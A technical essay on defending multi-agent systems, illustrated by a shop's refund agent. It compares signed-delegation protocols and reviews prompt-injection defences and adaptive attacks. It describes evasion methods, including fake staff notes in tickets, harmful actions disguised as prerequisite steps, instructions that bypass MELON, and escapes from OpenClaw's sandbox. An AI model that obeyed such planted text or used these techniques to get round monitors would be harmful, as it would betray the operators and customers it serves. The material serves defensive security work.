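Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained a lie, such as an invented event, a forged record, a replay or a widened grant. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%).

In five of the accepted lies, the sender cited a passing test run, although the suite had since failed after a code change. In the other five, the sender cited a file's contents from before a later change. The evidence was genuine in all ten cases. In a PCM claim, the sender states that something happened and chooses which records to show, so it can leave out whatever happened afterwards. The receiver can limit the problem by refusing old evidence.

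Ghosh set four targets before the first run. PCM met two. It never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message. It missed the target of accepting no lies. It also proved only 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%), short of the required 99%, because it counted a web server's "not found" reply as a failure to reach the server.

The 1.4% does not estimate how PCM would do against new attacks. PCM's first version accepted 23 of 687 lies, including some in which an approval for 5 dollars supported a request for 50. Ghosh corrected the specification and both verifiers, added 47 messages to check the fixes, and ran the test again. That is a good way to improve a protocol, but the final score comes largely from lies that had already shaped the design, and Ghosh chose the types of lie himself.

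He compared PCM with other protocols by modelling their published rules, without running their software. HTTP signatures with a replay check accepted 682 of the 712 lies. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose signed mandates record a buyer's authorization for a purchase, accepted 504. But 450 of the lies concerned tests, web hosts and files, which payment mandates don't cover, so the 90 lies about authority make a fairer comparison for the shop. HTTP signatures accepted all of these, AP2 accepted 21 and PCM accepted none.

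A PCM message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, and the evidence never has to enter the model's input. The sender waits about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records. For a small shop, the larger burden is probably running both the signer and the programs that execute important calls somewhere the agent can't interfere with them.

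### Authority that can only shrink

At every step, PCM makes the comparison of powers that was missing from the prototype by Donno and colleagues. Say the shop adds a coordinator agent that assigns each ticket to one of several readers. In the morning, the owner grants the coordinator authority to request refunds of up to 200 euros and to pass that authority on. When the ticket about order 81 arrives, the coordinator asks for a smaller grant for one reader:

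| | Coordinator's grant | Reader's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 20,000 cents | Up to 12,000 cents |
| Order | Any | 81 only |
| Expires | 18:00 | 13:00 |
| May be passed on | Yes | No |

The reader's grant contains a hash of the coordinator's, which ties the two together. PCM uses a fixed table of comparisons to check that the reader's grant is no wider than the coordinator's. For example, "up to 12,000" fits within "up to 20,000", and leaving out one of the coordinator's limits counts as widening. The signer makes the comparison before it signs, and the receiver repeats it, which helps if the signer has a bug. Ghosh used the log key to re-sign 11 grants that a correct signer should have refused, and the verifiers rejected them all.

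A hostile ticket could still take over the reader. The reader could then ask for 120 euros on order 81 whether or not the shop owes the money, and the request would carry a correct signature and a valid grant. Ghosh replies that PCM complements defences against prompt injection. Those defences make a takeover less likely, while PCM limits what the hijacked agent can get other agents to believe and do. Here, it couldn't ask for 200 euros or act on order 82. This gain depends on somebody keeping the grants small. A 200-euro grant for any order, valid all day, would constrain a hijacked agent much less.

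The limit also applies to each request separately. Two new requests for 120 euros each both satisfy a 200-euro limit, although they add up to 240. PCM's replay check won't stop the second, because it isn't a copy. The refund service still has to add up what it has paid on each order. The shop could also put a single request identifier in each grant and refuse to pay twice for the same identifier.

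### Three other designs

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets agents narrow authority without asking a central signer. In *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the first block of a token states who started the task, which tools the agents may use, how much they may spend and how many times they may delegate. Each agent that delegates adds a block with tighter limits and signs it with its own key. In one example, the spending limit falls from 5 dollars to 50 cents and then to 10 cents, while the permitted tools go from all tools to search only. The token caps spending but doesn't track the running total, which Prakash leaves to the surrounding software.

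When the work is finished, the last agent can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost. The block is only the agent's own report unless the delegating agent or an outside party confirms it, so it has the weakness PCM was built to avoid.

AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which repeated six attacks 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules that AIP itself introduces, a maximum number of delegations and a required statement of purpose, so they are weak evidence of how AIP compares with other designs. AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of a two-agent task that lasted 2.75 seconds, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the language model.

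Dalugoda proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), which records authority without enforcing it. A person's system signs a token that identifies her, a session and, in ordinary language, the purpose she approved. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry with a signature that covers all the earlier entries. Other software has to decide whether an action, such as a refund of 120 euros, fits the stated purpose.

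Version 0.1 signs every entry with the issuer's key. An entry shows that someone with that key recorded the step, but it doesn't show that the named agent performed it. To add an entry, an agent must either ask the issuer or hold the key. An agent that holds the key can rewrite the whole token. In the reimbursement experiment, the hospital's agent rewrote the patient's authorization this way. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in version 0.2.

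The paper's claim that HDP detects the removal of any entry also seems too strong. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the later signatures, but an agent that deletes the latest entries leaves a shorter chain whose signatures are all still valid. The receiver should at least check that the last entry names the agent it is dealing with.

According to Ghosh, AP2's mandates record who authorized a purchase, within what limits and until when, and they bind that authority to the agent's key. A merchant can then check that a buyer permitted her agent to spend the money. Mandates were not made for refunds, and version 0.2 does not support delegation from one agent to another.

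| Proposal | What the signatures bind | Can agents narrow it? | How it ends | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | Approver, sender, type of request and limits | Yes, through the signer | Expiry, within 24 hours for a first grant | Version 0.1, with two verifiers and 187 test cases |
| AIP | Each agent's identity, tools, budget and purpose | Yes, with their own keys | Expiry, preferably within an hour; optional revocation list | Individual IETF draft, with Python and Rust code |
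| HDP | Person, purpose, session and list of steps | No | Expiry, after 24 hours by default, or a change of session | Individual IETF draft, with a TypeScript library |
| AP2 | Buyer, purchase limits and the agent's key | No delegation between agents | Expiry | Version 0.2, under the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards |

Dalugoda presents HDP as a tool for accountability and does not claim that it prevents prompt injection. If an agent acts without a valid token, an auditor can see that the authorization is missing. He concedes that a hijacked agent with a valid token could add a genuine entry that describes its action falsely. For a refund, a record that only helps afterwards is a poor substitute for a limit, though it could help the shop find out which tickets the attacker used.

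### Storing and revoking keys

Dalugoda, Prakash and Ghosh all let the receiver check authority without contacting a central server. The check is fast and works when the network is down, but the receiver won't learn that someone has withdrawn a grant. All three therefore rely mainly on grants that expire quickly. If the owner grants authority for an hour at 12:00 and discovers at 12:10 that an attacker controls the reader, the grant remains valid for another 50 minutes.

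The Intent Provenance Protocol, a competing draft, instead requires a check against a revocation registry before every action. Dalugoda objects that this makes every action depend on a central service. He is probably right about reading a web page, but the objection is weaker for a refund, because the payments agent has to contact the refund service anyway, and that service could check whether the owner has withdrawn her approval.

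PCM offers a partial remedy. Its signer does not sign messages for an agent the operator has suspended, so at 12:10 the owner could stop the reader from making new requests even though its grant hasn't expired. Messages already signed would still pass until the receiver's replay window closes, which by default is five minutes after signing.

This doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the signer's key, which in version 0.1 signs messages, grants and the log. The thief could forge the owner's approval and a log that contains it. Receivers can ask independent witnesses to countersign the log's root, which makes a false history harder to pass off, but the witnesses don't countersign messages or grants. Once the shop discovers the theft, every receiver has to remove the key, and legitimate requests signed with it will fail too.

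Private keys also need safe storage. Dalugoda requires a secrets manager or dedicated hardware and forbids storing keys in source code, configuration files or environment variables, all of which an agent with a command shell can often read. In AIP, a temporary agent's public key is its identity, so the agent needs no registration, but it can't replace a leaked key without changing its identity.

### Records for an investigation

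After a wrong refund, the shop and the courier may need to reconstruct what their agents did. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) proposes a sealed record for this. The software captures selected events from an A2A exchange, such as the Agent Card the client chose, the requests and replies, and changes in a task's state. It links related events, combines all events in a Merkle tree, and signs the root together with a hash of the whole capture.

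An investigator can check the record without access to either company's systems. The verifier first checks whether anyone has changed the record, then applies six rules. One rule checks for a card that closely resembles a trusted card but has a different publisher, and another checks for an agent that used a skill not listed on its card. The verifier then reports that the record is consistent, indicates an anomaly, is inconclusive as evidence, or is unacceptable.

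In 240 runs, the verifier found the anomaly in all 120 where one was planted and raised no false alarms in the other 120. These results are weaker than they look because Alshammari and colleagues wrote the scenarios to fit the six rules, and the small language model that chose the actions made the same choice in all 20 repetitions of each scenario. They also didn't systematically test whether the design detects records altered after signing, which is its main purpose. The hashes and signatures it uses are well understood, so a failure would most likely come from the code around them.

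Checking a typical record took 1.61 milliseconds, and checking one with 1,000 events and links took about 31 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. But a record may be incomplete. The seal protects only what the software captured, and a compromised agent host could omit an event or record a false one before signing. A valid record also doesn't establish who was responsible or why an agent acted. An attacker could also substitute an older, genuine record unless the investigator has an independent note of the expected root.

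If the courier's agent had drawn out a customer's details through repeated questions, none of the six rules would flag it. An employee could still see from the preserved exchange what the courier's agent asked and what the reader answered. If both companies keep their own sealed records, an investigator can compare them and could start with any event that appears in only one.

### The state of the standards

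The IETF has finished standards for some of the parts, including HTTP Message Signatures. RFC 9942 and RFC 9943, both from 2026, cover signed statements in append-only logs, which their developers intended for software supply chains. None of the three defines how one agent passes limited authority to another.

The proposals that do are still drafts. HDP went to the IETF working group on remote attestation as an individual submission, which anyone can make and which carries no IETF endorsement. Dalugoda acknowledges that adoption would require community review and working implementations.

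Prakash reviewed four other IETF drafts from early 2026. One combines existing identity systems into a model for agents, but its authorization section consisted of "TODO Security". Another binds an agent's identity to its owner's, though only for exchanges between two parties. A third adds details about agents to ordinary signed tokens, and the fourth covers creating and removing agents' accounts. Prakash's assessment should be read with some caution because he is promoting a rival design and gives it full marks on all seven properties he chose to compare. Readers can verify the unfinished authorization section more easily than his scores.

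OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gave insecure communication between agents its own entry in 2025. The entry may lead companies to ask their suppliers about signing, but it doesn't provide a shared format. If the shop and the courier want signed delegation now, they have to choose a draft, agree on its version, exchange keys themselves and be prepared to change their software when the draft changes.

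## Separating outside text from instructions and limiting its effects

A hijacked reader agent can still hold a valid grant and sign its requests correctly, because the hostile text arrives in a ticket that the agent has to read. The shop can try to stop the model from obeying that text, and can also design the system to limit what the model can do if it obeys.

### Marking outside text

OpenClaw marks outside text at its webhook endpoint. OpenClaw Lab's *Webhooks*, a copy of earlier OpenClaw documentation, says that hook payloads get a content wrapper by default and that the setting `allowUnsafeExternalContent` removes it for a particular hook. OpenClaw's own page, *Prompt injection*, lists the same setting for individual hooks, the Gmail connection and scheduled jobs, and tells operators to keep it off in production. It also advises them to treat payloads as untrusted even when they come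 from the operators' own systems. The shop's helpdesk is one such system, since it delivers tickets written by customers.

The wrapper labels the text as external, and on some routes it adds a longer security notice. Before wrapping the text, OpenClaw removes certain character strings that self-hosted models may treat as the start of a new turn in the conversation. Otherwise, a ticket containing one of these strings could seem to end the customer's text and begin a system message. OpenClaw describes this step as closing one specific bypass, and it does not make the rest of the ticket less persuasive to the model.

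By default, OpenClaw also rejects a session key chosen by the caller. Operators can write mappings, templates that turn any service's payload into a request for the agent. A template can build the session key from a payload field. These templates caused the session-key flaw mentioned earlier, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.4.20, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45002* (2026).

The repair complicates the use of OpenClaw's ready-made Gmail mapping, which builds its key from each message's identifier. An operator who uses the mapping has to allow caller-chosen keys. OpenClaw's *Hooks* suggests allowing only keys that begin with `hook:gmail:`, or replacing the mapping with one that has a fixed key.

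The software enforces the session rule, whereas the wrapper only informs the model. Like a role label, it is one cue among several.

### Trained priority and detectors

Developers also train models on outside text that contains planted commands, so that the models learn to complete the user's task and ignore those commands. StruQ combines this training with a fixed format that separates the request from the data. MetaSecAlign uses preference training, which teaches the model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones.

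A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. The operator sets a threshold and blocks anything above it. This needs no change to the agent, but when attacks are rare, most of the blocked tickets can be legitimate. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 tickets a day, two of them hostile, and its detector catches 90% of hostile tickets and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. It will block about 1.8 hostile tickets and 10 legitimate ones a day, so about 85% of the blocked tickets will be legitimate.

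A detector with high published scores can still be weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Attention Tracker, which perfectly ranked attacks above harmless text on standard tests but missed 69% of another set of attacks. When attackers added only separator characters, it missed every attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these defences looked effective because their developers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Their automated attacks wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, kept the best and revised them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

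Ten of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, and the table shows eight of them. The other two deal with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves.

| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
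| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Not given | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | Not given | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting is the most similar of these to OpenClaw's wrapper. Competition participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of carrying out that request.

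MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent isn't summarizing.

The detectors failed because many successful attacks read like ordinary business notes, such as a policy about logging a change, and a detector that blocked those would also block a lot of legitimate text. Stacking several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks either, though Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

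These rates describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the automated tests on detectors, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer of the shop never would. But an attacker could practise on his own copy of any of the four detectors except Model Armor, which was proprietary. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show how often one customer would succeed.

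### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenClaw's documentation cites a 2026 competition with 272,000 attacks on 41 agent scenarios, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. That rule makes sense for an assistant whose user reads its replies. But when a webhook starts an agent at night, no one is reading its replies, so an attack could succeed without hiding anything, and the competition's rates may understate how often such attacks succeed.

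The same model did much worse when an attacker could keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites Anthropic's figures for tests of coding agents, in which an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real rates are lower, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A limit on tickets per account therefore reduces the shop's risk, but some attacks will need only a few tickets.

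*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed less than 1% of the time on attacks carried over from this kind of human competition. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, asked whether this meant the problem was solved or only that the attackers had stopped improving.

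The test has 100 scenarios, with tools from 53 fields of work. In each, the attacker tries to make the agent call a tool that is harmless in itself but unrelated to the user's task. In one example, a user arranges a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text meant to make the agent record somebody's vital signs. If the goal were harmful, a model might refuse because it recognized the harm, even if it would otherwise obey text in a document. A harmless goal rules out that reason for refusing. The test is relevant to the shop because a refund of 120 euros doesn't look harmful either.

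The attacker is a swarm of agents organized in teams. Each agent writes a candidate text, tests it, sees its score and tries again. The agents post notes for their team and can see other teams' best candidates. Successful texts go into a collection of strategies for later attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues found that the swarm's attacks still succeeded, even against models that had seemed robust on public tests. Every target was less resistant when the researchers used a more capable model as the attacker. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, showed very little resistance. The researchers had switched off Google's additional protections around Gemini, so the results describe the models alone, as a shop would use them if it added no protection of its own.

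A better model reduces the number of successful attacks, but attackers can use better models too. OpenClaw recommends choosing a strong model as the first and easiest layer of defense, and relying on tool policy, approvals and sandboxes to protect anything the operator can't risk losing.

### Keeping the raw text away from the planner

An older approach, which Willison described in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, divides the work between two models. A planner chooses the tool calls without seeing any outside text, which goes to a quarantined reader that has no tools. OpenClaw similarly recommends that a reader agent without tools summarize the text and pass the summary to the main agent. This helps, but the summary is free text, so a hostile ticket can still make the reader write an instruction into it.

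A typed output is much harder to misuse. The program gives the reader a schema, such as an order number and one of five kinds of complaint, and uses constrained decoding to allow only tokens that fit it. If the ticket contains an instruction to demand a refund, the schema has no field where the reader could write the demand.

Microsoft's FIDES builds on this pattern, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain. The program attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label states whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and its permitted readers are

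Readers(x, y) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

where ∩ means "the people on both lists". Suppose the customer and the staff may read the delivery address for order 81, while the courier and the staff may read the courier's contract. Only the staff may then read a message that contains both.

For a task that begins with a trusted request, FIDES works as follows:

1. The planner asks for a tool call, for example to fetch a ticket.
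2. The program labels the result. If the result would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential, the program stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. If the planner needs a fact from the ticket, it has the quarantined reader extract one in a fixed format.
4. Before a tool call that has consequences, ordinary code compares the labels with the operator's policy and allows or blocks the call.

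The last step applies a rule Kenneth Biba formulated in the 1970s. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that integrity level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. A planner that has read a stranger's email can still answer questions about it, but it can't send money.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates outside text from instructions at the planning stage. It works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so nothing in a document can add a step. A special interpreter then runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record at every tool call.

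Neither design can hide everything, because in some tasks the next step depends on the data. Costa and colleagues distinguish these from tasks that have the same solution whatever the data contain. A planner can forward every ticket to the warehouse without looking inside the variable, but a decision about how to handle a complaint has to depend on some information from the ticket.

### Results and lost usefulness

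The researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in settings such as banking and office work, and 629 test cases in which a tool returns planted instructions. In its comparison of defences, *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. It also reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

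With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the policies off, practical attacks succeeded despite the hidden data and quarantined reader, so the check at the tool call was necessary. Under similar policy enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. The basic planner reads everything, so its context quickly becomes untrusted and the policy blocks its later calls. With the policy checks off, the additional machinery made FIDES 6.3% less useful than the basic planner.

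Somebody has to write the policies and assign the labels. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so this check also fails open. If the shop's developers label the ticket's text but forget the attachment's file name, FIDES will treat the file name as the shop's own data.

Tracking data from variable to variable also misses some leaks. If a program contacts an outside address only when a secret field has a certain value, the owner of that address can tell whether the field has that value by whether the request arrives, even though the program never sent the value itself. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind against its own system.

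All these results come from fixed attacks, which also made the earlier defences look strong. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports a small test of Progent against an adaptive attacker. Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of rules. By default, a language model writes these rules and can loosen them during a task. The attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorized step so that the model would permit it.

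| AgentDojo setting | Attack success, undefended | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one on average. The paper suggests that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. It dismisses the increase in banking as within one standard deviation, but the 1.8-point increase is larger than both deviations it reports, 0.7 and 1.3. The increase could still be chance, given three runs on a small selection of tasks.

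The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single handwritten attack. LaunchSafe, the company that ran it, builds security tools on this kind of defence, and the paper describes the result as preliminary. The drawbacks are clearer than the benefit. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed less than half as many Slack tasks. Completion did not fall on banking tasks, which are the closest to the shop's refunds, perhaps because such tasks need only a few predictable tools.

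### The refund ticket in such a design

Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund agent this way, and the customer who placed order 81 sends the ticket with the fake staff note. The receiving program checks the webhook, stores the ticket's text as untrusted and records which customer was logged in. Tickets don't require a model to plan the steps, so the shop's developers write a fixed sequence: extract the facts, look up the order, check the complaint and request a refund if the shop's records support one.

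The quarantined reader then turns the ticket into two fields. One is an order number from the list of this customer's orders, and the other is "damaged", "lost", "late", "wrong item" or "other". If the customer has three orders, the reader can produce only 3 × 5 = 15 outputs. The hostile ticket can influence which of the 15 comes out, so the attacker can convey at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits. The developers can go through all 15 and decide what should happen in each case, which they couldn't do for free text.

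A strict policy would block every refund that a ticket started, because both fields come from an untrusted source. The shop needs a rule for when to accept such a field as a basis for action, a step security researchers call endorsement. The refund service already checks the order's owner and the shop's records, and these checks can serve as the rule. The amount comes from the payment record, so the ticket can't influence it.

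| What the ticket contains | What the reader passes on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A false staff note that orders a refund | Order 81, damaged | The order to pay disappears, and the shop checks the damage as usual |
| Another customer's order number | Nothing, because the number isn't on the list | An employee looks at the ticket |
| The customer's own order 64 in place of 81 | Order 64, damaged | The shop checks the wrong order and pays only if its records support a refund |
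| A false claim that the parcel never arrived | Order 81, lost | The shop checks the courier's record and pays if that record is wrong |
| A request for another customer's address | Order 81, other | The reader has no access to addresses, so it can't reveal one |

The false claim about the lost parcel contains no injection. The reader reported it accurately, and the labels correctly show that it came from the customer, so the shop still needs the courier's record to check the claim.

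The reply to the customer needs separate treatment because CaMeL and similar systems control actions and aren't designed to protect people from misleading text. If the reader drafts the reply, the hostile ticket could make it promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The shop can take every sentence about money from a fixed template and let the model write only the apology.

Many requests don't fit such a small form. A customer who received one broken cup in a set of six may want a partial refund, a replacement or advice on repairing it. With only two fields, the agent has to send her to an employee. The shop could add fields for these cases, but each new field gives an attacker more outputs to choose from. A free-text field for "other details" would be the most convenient addition, but it would let an attacker pass arbitrary text through the form, which the form was meant to prevent.

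### Four kinds of integrity

In May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argued that defences need a shared definition of what they are supposed to achieve. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions and is correct only if the instructions do what the text prescribes. An agent similarly translates a user's wishes into tool calls. The paper divides correctness into four properties:

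- Instruction integrity: every action goes back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: data go only where their origin permits.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: every tool does only what its description states.

The paper classifies 11 defences and finds none that covers all four. It rates CaMeL as fully protecting the first two and not protecting the other two. The full rating for data flow seems generous, given the leaks that CaMeL's own developers found. Detectors partly protect the first three, because removing an injection helps with each, but they guarantee none of them.

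Judgment integrity has the most to do with the customer's lie. If q is the user's request, d the outside data and J(q, d) the agent's decision, then adding irrelevant text δ to the data should leave the decision unchanged:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

In this formula, ⊕ means adding the text to the data. The text is irrelevant if it wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. Suppose the customer adds that everyone at the shop agrees hers is the clearest case they have ever seen. This has no bearing on whether the parcel arrived, so the reader's output should be the same with or without it. The shop can test this by adding such sentences to old tickets and counting how often the fields change. This test can find failures but can't prove there are none.

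The definition is less clear about the lie itself. If the correct reasoner knows where the parcel is, the false claim is irrelevant and shouldn't change the decision, but no model could meet that standard by reading the ticket alone. If the correct reasoner knows only what the ticket says, the claim is highly relevant and can change the decision under the definition. Either way, the shop needs the courier's record. Qu and colleagues describe judgment integrity as the least developed of the four, because a program can't keep the evidence away from a model that has to judge it.

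### Containing work that a message starts

The shop should still assume that some hostile text will take control of a model. It can then limit what that model can access during the run and what persists afterwards.

Starting a fresh session for each event keeps one customer's ticket out of the next customer's conversation. OpenClaw does this by default, but some information can still leave the session. When a hook run has no delivery address, OpenClaw can add a completion event to the agent's main session. According to older documentation copied by OpenClaw Lab, a summary always went there. A model that has just read a hostile ticket could repeat the ticket's instruction in such a summary, and the main session might have more powerful tools. Operators can turn off announcements for successful runs, but failed runs still produce an event.

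Starting a fresh session also doesn't change the agent's permissions. OpenClaw warns that its Gmail mapping isolates each message's conversation but uses the default agent, with access to all its tools and files, unless the operator names a restricted agent.

**An agent that handles outside messages should not write to long-term memory unless it needs to**, which is rare. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a single email could plant a false memory. If the agent does need to write to memory, the program should store the origin of each entry, so that a note based on a ticket is still treated as untrusted when another session reads it months later. Qu and colleagues include this in their definition of data flow integrity.

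**Sandboxing is optional in OpenClaw.** If it is off and the operator hasn't chosen where commands should run, they run on the gateway's own machine. Explicitly setting commands to run in the sandbox is safer because they fail if no sandbox is available. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that restricts access to files, system calls and the network.

Operators need to test these limits from inside the sandbox. Qu and colleagues cite work by the security company Snyk, which found ways past OpenClaw's sandbox because the software didn't enforce the configured boundaries at runtime. Code that prepares the message may also run outside the reader's sandbox. In OpenClaw, custom programs that convert a payload run as trusted gateway code, so an error in one could expose the whole gateway.

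The credentials for a run can be as limited as a signed grant and expire quickly. For the ticket about order 81, the shop's runtime can issue a credential that only allows reading that order and requesting one refund on it, and that expires after ten minutes. The runtime can also keep the credential outside the sandbox and add it to approved requests as they leave, so that the model never has a key it could reveal.

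**Restricted outbound access.** The refund agent needs to contact the shop's order database and refund service, and probably nothing else. A short list of permitted hosts stops it from sending customer data to a stranger's server. The shop should still check each host on the list, because a permitted service might forward requests elsewhere, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. It should exclude hosts that forward requests to an address the caller supplies, and hosts where outsiders can read what the agent posts.

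**Spending limits.** The refund service can cap the amount refunded per order, per customer and per day. Suppose automatic refunds normally total about 500 euros a day and the shop sets the daily limit at 800. If nobody checks the log over a three-day weekend, an attacker can take at most 2,400 euros. Without the limit, the loss would depend on how many tickets the attacker could send. However, an attacker who uses up the 800 euros by nine in the morning delays everyone else's refunds until an employee steps in. Per-customer limits make that harder.

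The refund agent has to be able to request refunds, so a hijacked run can request an improper one within every limit above, and the sandbox won't block it. Qu and colleagues point out that sandboxes in general don't prevent unintended actions that their permissions allow.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In its "Agents Rule of Two" from October 2025, Meta proposed that until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

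The original refund agent has all three, because it reads tickets, looks up customers' orders and pays out money. By this rule, it shouldn't act alone. A developer can apply the rule in a few minutes, without knowing how good the model is.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to one of the pairs it permits. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to anything private. For example, a hostile ticket could make an agent close every open complaint at the shop. Making an exception for this pair would make the rule more accurate but much more complicated.

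A developer can also easily appear to satisfy the rule by splitting an agent in two, so that the reader agent has the first property and the payments agent has the other two. But if the reader sends free text to the payments agent, the payments agent is also processing untrusted input and has all three properties. A developer should count the properties across all the agents that a message can influence. The typed form helps by limiting that influence to 15 known outputs, although the order number and complaint type remain untrusted.

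### Approval for steps that can't be undone

CaMeL and several other systems ask the user to approve an action when untrusted data have to influence it. This is reasonable for a refund, since the shop may not get the money back. However, Costa and colleagues and *Adaptive Evaluation* both warn that people who approve many routine requests may stop reading them, and that an attacker can also try to deceive the person who approves. Neither measures how quickly attention declines or how many bad requests people let through. *Adaptive Evaluation* proposes recording how often a defence asks for approval, which would at least show how much work it creates.

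Fatigue seems likely when almost every request is legitimate. If the shop asks its owner to approve 40 refunds a day and one hostile request arrives each month, she will see about 1,200 requests for every one she should refuse. She would be right more than 99.9% of the time if she approved them all without reading.

The shop can ask the owner for approval less often. Refunds under 50 euros could go through automatically if the records support them, and the daily limit would cap the losses. Requests for larger amounts, or on orders where the customer and the courier disagree, would still go to her. The approval page should take its facts from the shop's records, because CaMeL's protections don't cover text written for a person.

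A delay can make some payments reversible for a while. If the refund service holds each payment for six hours before it instructs the payment service, an employee can look at the day's refunds together and cancel any that seem wrong. Twelve refunds for lost parcels from the same courier in one afternoon would stand out, even though each might look ordinary on its own approval page. Most customers would probably not notice the extra wait, because card refunds often take several days anyway.
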